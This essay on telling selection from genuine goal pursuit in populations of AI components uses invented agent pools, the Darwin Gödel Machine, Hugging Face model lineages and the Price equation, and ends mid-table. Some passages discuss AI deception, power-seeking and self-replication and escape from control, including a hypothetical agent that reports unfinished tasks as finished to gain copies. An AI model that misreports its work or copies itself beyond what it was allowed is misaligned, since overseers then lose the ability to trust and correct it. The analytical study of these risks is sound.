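# Selection that looks like agency in populations of AI components

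## How a population can seem to pursue a goal that none of its members has

A population of AI components can move steadily towards an outcome that no component is pursuing. A component is any part of an AI system that people or programs can keep, copy or reuse on its own, such as a model, a prompt, an adapter (a small add-on that changes how a model behaves), a tool or a stored memory. If components with a certain trait survive or multiply more than others, the trait becomes more common from one round to the next. Evolutionary theory calls this selection, though the term does not imply that anyone made a choice. From outside, the trend may look like the work of an agent with a goal. AI safety researchers need to tell the two apart, because a developer who misreads the cause will probably fix the wrong thing.

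In an invented example, a company keeps a pool of 100 AI agents, each a language model with a prompt, tools and notes from earlier work. At the end of every month, the company deletes the agents that finished the fewest tasks and replaces them with copies of those that finished the most. A separate program slightly rewrites each copy's prompt to keep the pool varied. Each agent requests an amount of computing power before starting a task. After six months, an engineer notices that the average request has risen from 10 processor-hours per task to 14. Nobody at the company decided on this increase, and the written rule for copying agents does not mention computing power.

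### Four explanations of one trend

Selection among the agents would be enough to produce the rise. Agents that ask for more hours run out less often, so they finish more tasks and leave more copies. The request might come from a fixed line in the prompt, and an agent with that line would ask for just as much if the company chose which agents to copy at random. The average request rises because agents that ask for less disappear. The outcome depends on the retention rule, meaning whatever actually determines which components survive and multiply, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The company's written rule is about finished tasks, but in practice selection also favours agents that make large requests.

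Alternatively, the agents may be asking for more hours because of what they expect the hours to bring. An agent might have found in its notes that tasks fail when hours run short, and raised its request for that reason. It might also have worked out that productive agents get copied, which would worry the company much more. The goal could also belong to a program outside the pool of agents, such as the coordinator that hands out the tasks. It could be steering easy work to the heavy users because it expects this to lead to a larger computing cluster.

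The trend may also serve the purpose of somebody outside the pool. Suppose the manager of the company's data centre has a budget that grows with the centre's use, and she quietly amends the monthly list so that agents that use it heavily stay. She is then an outside selector, meaning a person, firm or program that chooses which components to keep for its own purposes. The mechanism is still selection, and the agents may be as aimless as before, but her aim sets the direction. The company is also an outside selector, but its aim is finished tasks, and growing requests are a side effect.

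Finally, the rise may come from chance or biased copying rather than from anything large requests achieve. If the company copies only three or four agents a month, one lineage (an agent together with its copies and modified copies) can take over the pool because it happened to draw easy tasks. Biologists call such chance changes drift. Or the rewriting program may tend to turn "ask for 10 hours" into "ask for at least 12 hours, to be safe". This copying bias would make requests grow in every lineage, whichever agents the company kept.

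All of these causes can operate in the same pool at once, and an average of 14 hours is compatible with any of them.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when selection occurs, reducing Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ; individuals that differ survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. While these principles hold, the population will change. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes his 1985 version, in which he calls the conditions variation, heredity and differential fitness, and describes heredity more simply as the resemblance of offspring to their parents. An AI component's fitness can be the number of copies it contributes to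 the next round, counting itself if it survives.

The principles do not require several things that people associate with evolution. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through culture as well as genes. They do not require competition for something scarce. Lewontin points out that two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still shift in proportion if one divides faster. The entities also need not be alive. He describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules into a mixture of chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. When the mixture also contained an inhibitor, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers and had enough raw material, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 40,000 to one within an hour. Without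 the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

In that experiment the enzyme did the copying. Selection in the biological sense can act on things that don't copy themselves, which matters for AI because a prompt or an adapter usually doesn't. Retroviruses are an example. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, notes that the infected cell makes both the RNA and the protein of each new virus particle, and that apart from accidents of recycling no matter passes from the parent particle to its offspring. Because retroviruses clearly evolve, he rejects the philosopher Jim Griesemer's proposal that reproduction requires offspring made from parts of their parents. He calls such entities scaffolded reproducers, which *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* describes as things that reproduce only by relying on machinery that is not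 their own. A prompt that a company's script pastes into a new agent is in much the same position as the virus.

Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, argues that natural selection can occur without copying. In its minimal form, it needs only memory, by which he means inheritance at the level of the population, and variation that affects fitness. Producing new adaptations also requires regeneration of the population. Papale develops this view partly by criticising the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, who holds that differences in persistence alone can be enough. Papale replies that a population that only loses members will most likely die out before any new trait can build up.

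Arithmetic on the company's pool supports his point. Suppose the pool began with 50 agents that always ask for 8 hours and 50 that always ask for 12, an average of 10. If the company deletes 25 of the 8-hour agents and copies nothing, the average rises to 10.7, though no agent has changed. Deleting the other 25 raises the average to 12, the highest that deletion alone can take it, and leaves the pool at half its original size. Copying the survivors restores the pool's size but leaves the average at 12. The same rule can raise the average to 14 only if some copies differ from their originals and ask for 13 or 15 hours. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, make a related distinction for social entities between subset selection, which removes members of an existing set, and generative selection, in which imperfect copying keeps supplying new candidates.

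Reuse can also serve as copying. If several agents retrieve a stored note and paraphrase it into new notes, the original has left descendants, even though its file stayed where it was. Researchers dispute whether AI systems in the wider economy already meet Lewontin's conditions, but a company that copies its most productive agents has plainly created those conditions among its own agents.

### Results that nobody aimed at

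Economists faced a version of this problem in the mid-twentieth century. Textbook theory treated firms as if they maximised profit, while critics objected that no manager knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection but argued that much of the theory still holds. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap, so a manager who wants to maximise profit cannot tell which action to take. The market nevertheless removes firms that make losses and keeps those that make some profit, whether through reasoning or luck. The surviving firms need only do better than their actual rivals, which may be performing poorly.

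He illustrated the point with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so travellers on the other roads soon run out of petrol and all the remaining traffic is on that one. An observer might praise the foresight of its drivers. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

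Another of Alchian's examples is closer to the company's pool. Wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says he does not adjust his labour force. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive and the average ratio of labour to capital falls. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that firms had cut back on labour because wages rose, even though no firm had adjusted its labour force.

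The falling average ratio is not evidence against planning, because planning and selection would both produce it. Alchian held that foresight is sufficient but not necessary for such a shift, and he added that he did not think it was absent. A good part of his essay is about firms that imitate successful rivals or proceed by trial and error.

The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists in a firm or passes to others. Winter was in effect asking for heredity. If the travellers drew a new road by lot every morning, having been on the right road yesterday would not improve anyone's chances today, and the traffic would never settle. The company's agents have heredity as long as the rewriting program leaves most of each prompt unchanged.

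Survival alone does not even show that selection was at work. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, with heirs taking over, a dozen or so. Similarly, if the company deleted half of its agents at random each month, one or two of the original hundred would on average survive all six rounds, and an engineer who examined those two could no doubt find merits in their prompts.

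The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to account for the admirable designs that selection often produces. The larva of the caddis fly builds a sieve that strains food from running water. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, observes that the reasons for the sieve's design are strikingly similar to those for a lobster trap's. People who make lobster traps understand most of those reasons and have even explained them in patent applications. The caddis fly's reasons are not represented anywhere, either in its brain or in the process of natural selection. Dennett calls them "free-floating rationales". A cuckoo chick, for example, gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without needing to understand the connection.

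A large request in an agent's prompt can have a rationale of this kind. The request is there because agents that carried it finished their tasks, and an auditor who explained it that way would be right, even though the explanation may appear nowhere in the prompt, the model or the company's files. So the fact that a behaviour makes sense is rather weak evidence that anything in the system had the reason for it in mind.

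In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett finds only differences of degree between selection and intelligent design. He grants that selection "can only filter", since the variants it works on arise without regard to what would be appropriate, but he notes that some real engineers also adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them. Elsewhere he argues that natural selection, under the name of Mother Nature, can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that the beliefs explain nothing, because Mother Nature simply does what she "desires" to do. Von Bülow seems to be right about this. A belief helps to explain behaviour when it could be false and mislead the believer, and a monthly deletion of the least productive agents involves no such belief. Dennett may still be right that no sharp line separates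 selection from engineering, but differences of degree can be large and measurable.

### Goal pursuit as sensitivity to consequences

A system pursues a goal when it acts because of the outcome it expects, so its behaviour changes when it learns that the outcome would be different. Measuring goal pursuit therefore means measuring how behaviour depends on expected results. In the 1993 exchange, Ringen, one of Dennett's critics, similarly suggests that principles of purpose let one predict how a system will respond to new circumstances. Dennett answers that no system, human or otherwise, meets this standard perfectly. This is a good reason to treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree, but hardly to give up the idea.

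Suppose the company tells its agents, truthfully, that every hour beyond the tenth will now sit idle. An agent whose request comes from a fixed line in its prompt will keep asking for 14 hours. An agent that was asking for more in order to finish its tasks will cut its request if it understands the message. An agent that sought computing power for its own sake might also keep asking for the extra hours, so to detect that goal the company would have to change whether a request brings any computing power at all. Formal tests of goal pursuit make this kind of comparison precise.

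The agent itself also has to be sensitive to consequences. A pool under selection is sensitive to them too, as the Chicago traffic was. If large requests began to make agents wait in a queue, and so finish fewer tasks, the average request would eventually fall. This would happen over several months, as some agents replaced others in response to results already recorded. An agent that pursues a goal changes its own requests, and can do so before any bad result has come in.

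### Selection, control and search inside one mind

A well-known distinction from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, helps to explain this but does not fully settle it. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A selection process tries out candidates, receives feedback on each and eventually outputs one of them. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution and scores it. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to use its sensor readings to correct its course in flight, because it cannot fly ten trajectories and keep the best.

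Demski lists his examples roughly from least to most agent-like: a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program. He was responding to an essay on "mesa-optimizers" in which an optimiser is a system that searches internally for options scoring high on an explicitly represented objective. A missile that steers by formula is not an optimiser under that definition, but Demski suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before they begin to search. Sensitivity to consequences is a different criterion again. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature, but if the heater breaks it keeps calling for heat, because it does not predict what effect that will have.

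Demski's "selection" covers more than selection among components, which makes the term ambiguous when applied to a pool of them. A chess program that considers many moves and plays the one with the best score is performing selection in Demski's sense, although this happens inside one program during one turn and no component survives or multiplies. Natural selection and the company's monthly round of deleting and copying also count. So does the process by which an agent in the pool drafts five possible requests, predicts how the task would go under each, and submits the most promising. By the test of sensitivity, that agent is pursuing a goal. Reporting that "selection" raised the average would therefore leave unclear whether the rise came from the monthly round or from agents pursuing a goal, which is what the company needs to know.

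Learning complicates the vocabulary further, because it too can be described as selection. Psychologists' Law of Effect holds that rewarded responses become more frequent. Dennett (1974) describes the law as presupposing a population of stimulus-response pairings, from which reinforcement selects the useful ones and makes them recur, while the rest fail to reproduce. These pairings do multiply, but within a single animal, which learns as a result.

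Demski admits that he is still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control. He considers whether selection corresponds to offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control to online ones, where every step counts. But he gives evolution as a counterexample, because he regards it as obviously selection even though it looks more like an online process. He also considers the view that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, so that a game-playing program can be analysed as either. His account of how one process produces the other is more useful for the company's purposes.

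### When selection produces goal pursuit

Demski notes that effective controllers very often come out of a search. Engineers train a neural network to steer a robot by trying many versions in a simulator, and natural selection tests genetic code by whether it survives. The company could easily run such a search without meaning to. Suppose some of its tasks need 5 hours and others 20. An agent that always requests 12 wastes time on the short tasks and fails the long ones. An agent that estimates what each task needs and requests that much finishes more tasks and leaves more copies. After enough rounds, the company's retention rule will have filled the pool mostly with agents that pursue the goal of finishing tasks.

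Selection and goal pursuit can therefore both operate in the same pool, although the list of four explanations might suggest that they are rivals. The question of which one describes the pool often has no good answer, but one can ask which produced a given change. Suppose that over the first four months the average request rose from 10 hours to 12. Each lineage kept asking for about as much as before, but the lineages that estimate their needs, and happen to ask for more on average, displaced the rest. In the fifth month the company began to accept longer tasks. The estimating agents raised their requests, and the average reached 14 before the next round of deletions. Selection produced the first rise. The agents' pursuit of finished tasks produced the second, although few agents in the pool would have been able to respond that way without the earlier selection.

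## Describe the population: what is copied, what varies and who selects

Selection and goal pursuit can both raise an average, and an investigator can't tell which caused a particular rise without knowing what the population consists of. The investigator should therefore begin with a short written record of six things: the unit (the thing that is copied), what a copy inherits, how variants arise, the retention rule, who or what applies that rule, and how long one round of replacement takes. If all 100 agents in the company's pool run on one language model, which the company rents from an outside developer, the record might look like this.

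| Entry | The company's pool |
|---|---|
| Unit | An agent's prompt, with the notes attached to it |
| Inheritance | A copy starts with the original's prompt and notes; all agents share the same model |
| Variation | A program slightly rewrites the prompt of each copy |
| Retention rule | As written: copy the agents that finish the most tasks and delete those that finish the fewest. In practice: this probably also favours large requests for computing power |
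| Who applies it | A monthly script, on the company's behalf, unless the data-centre manager has amended the list |
| Length of a round | One month |

The record can include both the written retention rule and the actual one, though the remark about large requests is still only a hypothesis. The entry on who applies the rule should name the script that does the copying and anyone who can change the list. The length of a round limits what selection can explain. If requests jump in the second week of a month, that month's deletions cannot be the cause, because they have not happened yet.

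### When the unit is wrong

Suppose the company stops deleting and copying agents and gives them a shared store of 100 notes. In half of the notes the advice is to ask for 8 hours, and in the other half it is to ask for 12. Before each task an agent retrieves a note at random and follows it, so the average request is 10 hours. Every week a clean-up program deletes the 25 notes that preceded the most failures and duplicates the 25 that preceded the most successes. If the program deletes only 8-hour notes and duplicates only 12-hour notes, the average request is 11 hours after one week and 12 after two.

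Selection accounts for the whole rise in requested hours when the note is the unit. No note changed, and the agents followed their notes exactly as before. An investigator who takes the agent as the unit will see that no agent entered or left the pool and that all 100 now ask for about two hours more, so it will look as if the agents have learned that extra hours help.

An analyst can also choose too small a unit. The company copies whole prompts, so every line in a successful prompt spreads with the rest. If the prompts that ask for 12 hours also happen to tell the agent to use British spelling, British spelling will spread through the pool. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Someone who counted lines instead of prompts might wrongly conclude that British spelling helps agents finish tasks.

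Sometimes the change is in a part that the investigator was not tracking. If the outside developer replaces the language model, requests may jump in every lineage on the same day, and a record of prompts would not explain why. The investigator needs a separate record for each kind of component that can change, which for this company means prompts, notes and the model.

### Five properties and a lineage record

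Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors make a similar inquiry as part of ordinary AI risk management. Their letter, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, argues that an assessor should look beyond the model and find out whether the system around it contains a working evolutionary loop. They name five properties to check:

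- autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances;
- prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies that persist and pass to later versions;
- ways for variants to arise, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification;
- selection pressure from rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion;
- access to the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or institutional workflows.

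Persistence, variation and selection pressure are close to Lewontin's conditions. Replication and access have more to do with how dangerous the loop could become. The company's agents do not replicate autonomously, since a script makes every copy, but the pool still undergoes selection. Retroviruses also undergo selection without replicating autonomously. Autonomy matters because a company can switch off its own script more easily than it can stop agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh do not include the length of a round or who selects, perhaps because they want to grade risk rather than explain a trend.

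Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models and deployment configurations. Release would then depend on fixed conditions. For example, the system could not acquire cloud resources or deploy itself without supervision, and the developer would have to be able to revoke each variant. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are yes-or-no requirements, and they give no numbers for the five properties.

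To be useful for diagnosis, a lineage record must also include the components that left no copies. An engineer with records of only today's agents can trace their ancestry, but cannot tell whether agents with small requests left fewer copies or had never been common. The record should therefore list, for every component in every round, its parent or parents, the trait in question, whether the component survived, and how many copies it left.

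### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be found in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

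The system starts with a single agent, which consists of code and a language model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, a program picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature, and writes it into its code to make a new agent with the same language model. The program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks and, if it does well enough, on larger sets. The program adds the new agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

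The best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations, each of which made one new agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Along the way, the agents built themselves better editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

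The unit of selection here is the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues provided good evidence for this when they moved the code to other language models and the best later agent still outperformed the original. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the later agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. Someone who took the language model as the unit might wrongly conclude that the model had taught itself to program, although it did not vary within the population.

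Under the retention rule, a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, but the more working children it already has, the less likely the program is to pick it again, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance. It would therefore be wrong to write simply that the best scorers reproduce. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight might be its score divided by one plus the number of its children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children then has a weight of 10, while a childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of 20, so the program is twice as likely to pick the weaker agent. This mattered in practice, because two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored below their own parents.

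Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed. When the program kept only the latest working agent, a single bad rewrite made later improvements harder. The full system beat both versions, but neither comparison isolates the effect of favouring high scorers. Isolating it would require keeping the archive and picking parents at random. The result of that test is not obvious, because the variants are not random. A parent examines its failures and writes a variant intended to fix them, so some of the improvement may come from the agents' own pursuit of better scores.

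By Rana and Singh's list, the system has an evolutionary loop with narrow access to the outside world, since the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and little network access. Zhang and colleagues point out that reviewers can trace the agents' lineage through the archive. But the archive omits agents that failed, so finding out which parents tend to produce broken offspring would require the discarded agents as well.

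Later systems of this type change some of the entries. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). The record should name both what the program scores and what it copies, because here they differ. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An investigator would have to date the entry on variation for these two systems, because it may not hold from one round to the next.

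### Openly shared models

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models for others to download and adapt. Users may fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so it runs on smaller machines), add an adapter, or merge several models into one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered data on 1.86 million models on the site and reconstructed their family trees from what uploaders declared about each model's origin. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and has 147 members in five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, but only two of them have children.

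A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Laufer and colleagues mostly studied the text that describes a model, including its licence, languages and task, and they treat this text as the model's DNA. Related models do have much more similar descriptions than random pairs of models. But an uploader can change the listed licence without changing the weights, or retrain a model heavily without updating its description, so weights and descriptions need separate records.

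The descriptions change in consistent directions. Among about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15% had different licences. Of those changes, 84% fitted a single ordering, broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Some of the new licences may breach the terms of the parent's licence. Children list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English, and their documentation is on average about half as long. Siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which would be odd if the changes were random.

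Laufer and colleagues call these trends drifts and read them as signs that models are evolving under environmental pressure. In evolutionary theory, drift usually means change by chance, which these trends are not. They are not evidence of selection either, because each is a difference between parent models and their own children. A test for selection would compare how many children different models leave, for instance whether models with permissive licences leave more than models with restrictive ones.

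The shrinking documentation is a fairly clear case of copying bias, which can produce a trend without selection. About 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues found such labels only in the documentation of fine-tuned models and adapters, and suspect that they come from the software packages people use to make those models. If a package writes a short description every time, documentation will get shorter from parent to child whichever models people choose to adapt.

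An investigator also has to decide what counts as a copy. The model with the most children on Hugging Face is the image generator FLUX.1-dev, but the most downloaded is a program from Falconsai that detects explicit images. Counting children better shows which traits will reach later models, while counting downloads better shows what people run. The two measures can differ widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of adaptation, whereas Laufer and colleagues found family trees nearly 40 generations deep.

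Merged models add a complication because they have several parents. Any rule for dividing credit among the parents, such as half a copy to each of two, is a convention, and the investigator should write it down. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of family resemblance, partly because merges are still much rarer than other kinds of adaptation.

| Entry | Darwin Gödel Machine | Models on Hugging Face |
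|---|---|---|
| Unit | An agent's code | A model's weights, with a separate record for its description |
| Inheritance | The parent's code; the language model is the same for all | The weights of one parent or, in a merge, of several |
| Variation | The parent adds a feature after studying its own results | Users train, compress or combine models; their software may fill in the description |
| Retention rule | Working agents stay in the archive; the chance of becoming a parent rises with the score and falls with the number of children | Unwritten: whatever leads users to build on one model and not another |
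| Who applies it | A program that the researchers fixed in advance, with benchmarks that people wrote | Many users with different purposes, whom the site's rankings may influence |
| Length of a round | About two weeks for 80 new agents, or one every four hours or so | No common round; the investigator has to choose an interval, such as a month |

### Breeders or an ecosystem

Researchers disagree about how to fill in the last few entries for AI as a whole. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and among militaries will subject AI systems to natural selection. He holds that Lewontin's conditions are met because the systems differ, some do better than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. He expects the winners to be agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because natural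 selection usually favors selfishness.

Hendrycks's argument involves two units, companies and AI systems. A company that hands more decisions to AI may drive a cautious rival out of business. That would be selection among companies, and the winner's AI systems would spread with it whatever they were like. Hendrycks also believes that, among the AI systems a company could adopt, the selfish ones leave more copies, since he expects the most effective agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Fierce competition between companies does not establish this without further evidence.

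The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian along dimensions such as how faithfully offspring reproduce a trait, how smoothly fitness varies as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is a marginal case because developers borrow ideas across lineages, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea what a change will do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, also expects AI systems that design their successors to evolve very differently from organisms, because design, unlike random mutation, is strongly directed.

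Boudry and Friederich care most about whether an intelligent agent does the selecting. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, using the common biological criterion that humans control the animals' reproduction. (House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most of them choose their own mates.) Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so Boudry and Friederich do not equate domesticated with safe. They accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

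Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. They think AI is moving towards the second kind, for reasons that Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). When anyone can download a model's weights, the model is easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect what spreads. This, they write, "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, then a platform may select for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability.

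They also find the comparison with livestock misleading. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected for traits that had no bearing on their control of the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, and the worry is about agents that can run commands and copy files.

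Boudry's view of the Darwin Gödel Machine is more convincing than that of Müller and colleagues. They count it among the techniques that are edging closer to an ecosystem, but he objects that people set the benchmarks and so determine which agents reproduce. The agents write the variants, but in the published version they cannot alter the archive or the rule for picking parents.

For openly shared models, no single person or team sets the criteria. He calls this a "decentralized multi-breeder scenario" and notes that most domestication worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, many of whom were not trying to create a breed. He adds that when selectors want different things, AI systems should be less likely to converge on a single type, such as a selfish one.

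In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not address the point about many breeders, but argue that breeding itself can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

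Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that people bred animals by their outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is true, but it does little to address the worry about rare failures. A developer may distribute an overlooked fault in millions of identical copies, which could do much more harm than a vicious streak that a breeder overlooks in one dog.

Boudry also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. Boudry concludes that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This conclusion depends on the unit of selection, so it may hold for some populations and not others. Suppose the company's monthly list counts the tasks that agents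 report as finished. An agent that reports unfinished tasks as finished will then leave more copies, so its spread depends on deceiving the company, whether or not it intends to.

### When many choices add up to a rule that nobody intended

Selection by many people differs from natural selection because each copy exists as a result of something a person wanted. But the traits that spread may not be the ones people wanted. Boudry and Friederich concede that market competition can lead to results that no participant intended. They also discuss what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. The question is when unintended traits would spread among AI components.

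Imagine that the company's agents are public templates in a common pool. Half use little computing power (light templates) and half use a lot (heavy templates). Programmers, students and hobbyists each make a third of the copies. Programmers want code with few errors and students want complete answers. Requesting a lot of computing power helps with both, so these two groups are 1.5 times as likely to copy a given heavy template as a given light one. Hobbyists choose by writing style, which is unrelated to computing power. If the copies replace the old pool in every round, heavy templates make up 57% of it after one round and 93% after ten, although no user cared how much computing power a template used.

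If students have to pay for their own computing power and become 1.5 times as likely to copy a light template, their preference offsets that of the programmers and the heavy share stays at 50%. Boudry's argument about diverse selectors fits this case because different purposes cancel out when they favour opposite traits. In the original case, the selectors' purposes also differed but favoured the same trait.

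The result also depends on all three groups copying from the same pool. If programmers and hobbyists kept separate pools, the templates would diverge into two breeds: after ten rounds the programmers' pool would be 98% heavy, while the hobbyists' would still be half and half. In the common pool, the hobbyists also end up with mostly heavy templates, because those are what the other groups have left for them to copy. Sharing on a site such as Hugging Face is closer to the common pool, and merging combines even separate lineages.

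Selectors can correct an unintended trend if they notice it and care about it. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which became safer under fierce competition because passengers cared about crashes and airlines that neglected safety lost business. The users of the templates are in a weaker position to correct a trend. If somebody else pays for the computing power, they have little reason to check how much a template uses, and one user who does check and switches to a light template will barely change the pool.

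These templates are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, since people control all the copying. But that does not identify an outside selector whose goal explains the trend. The data-centre manager wants heavier use when she amends the company's list, but the programmers and students want accurate code and complete answers, and they could all truthfully explain their choice of templates without mentioning computing power. The record should therefore list what each group of selectors chose for, and state separately which traits their choices in fact favoured.

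## Split the change into selection and change within lineages

If a lineage record lists every component's parent, trait and number of copies, an investigator can divide a rise in the trait's average into two parts. One part comes from some lineages multiplying more than others, and the other comes from copies differing from their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in its full form in 1972, gives this division. Price meant it to cover every kind of selection, including selection outside biology, and using it takes only multiplication and averages.

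### The Price equation step by step

Each agent in the company's pool at the beginning of a month has a request, z, the number of processor-hours it asks for per task. By the end of the month it has left w copies, counting itself if it survives. The copies may ask for more or less than their parent did, and d is the average difference. Since a survivor counts as its own copy, d also includes any change in its request during the month.

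Only relative success affects an average, so we divide w by the average number of copies per agent. The result, v, is the agent's relative fitness. An agent with a v of 2 left twice as many copies as the average agent, and v averages 1 across the pool.

Each agent's copies ask for z + d on average, and their share of the new pool is proportional to v. The new average request is therefore the average of v × (z + d) over the original agents. Subtracting the old average of z leaves:

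change in the average = average of (v − 1) × z + average of v × d

Because v − 1 averages zero, the average of (v − 1) × z is the covariance of relative fitness and request, a standard measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if agents with large requests leave more copies than the others, and negative if they leave fewer. The equation then takes its usual form:

change in the average = Cov(v, z) + average of v × d

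The covariance is the selection term, and the average of v × d is the within-lineage term, which biologists usually call transmission. An agent that leaves no copies has no d, but its v is zero, so it adds nothing to the within-lineage term. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the same derivation for types of individual and stresses that descendants always count under their ancestor's type. If a 2-hour agent leaves a copy that asks for 4 hours, the copy still belongs to the 2-hour agent's lineage.

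### One curve, three histories

Of ten agents, five ask for 2 hours per task and five ask for 4, so the average is 3. A month later there are again ten agents, and the average is 3.4.

In case A, the 4-hour agents leave seven copies and the 2-hour agents leave three. The relative fitness of the 4-hour agents is 1.4 on average and that of the 2-hour agents is 0.6. The average of (v − 1) × z is therefore 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, for the 4-hour agents and −0.4 × 2, or −0.8, for the 2-hour agents. Each group is half of the pool, so the selection term is the mean of these two values, 0.4. Selection accounts for the whole rise because every copy is identical to its parent.

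In case B, every agent leaves one copy, which requests 0.4 hours more than its parent. Relative fitness is 1 for all ten agents, so the selection term is zero and the within-lineage term is 0.4 hours.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. In case C, the 2-hour agents leave seven copies and the 4-hour agents leave three. This difference alone would lower the average by 0.4. But every copy asks for 0.8 hours more than its parent, so the average rises to 3.4.

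| Case | Copies left by the 4-hour agents | Copies left by the 2-hour agents | Change from parent to copy | Selection term | Within-lineage term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | none | +0.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
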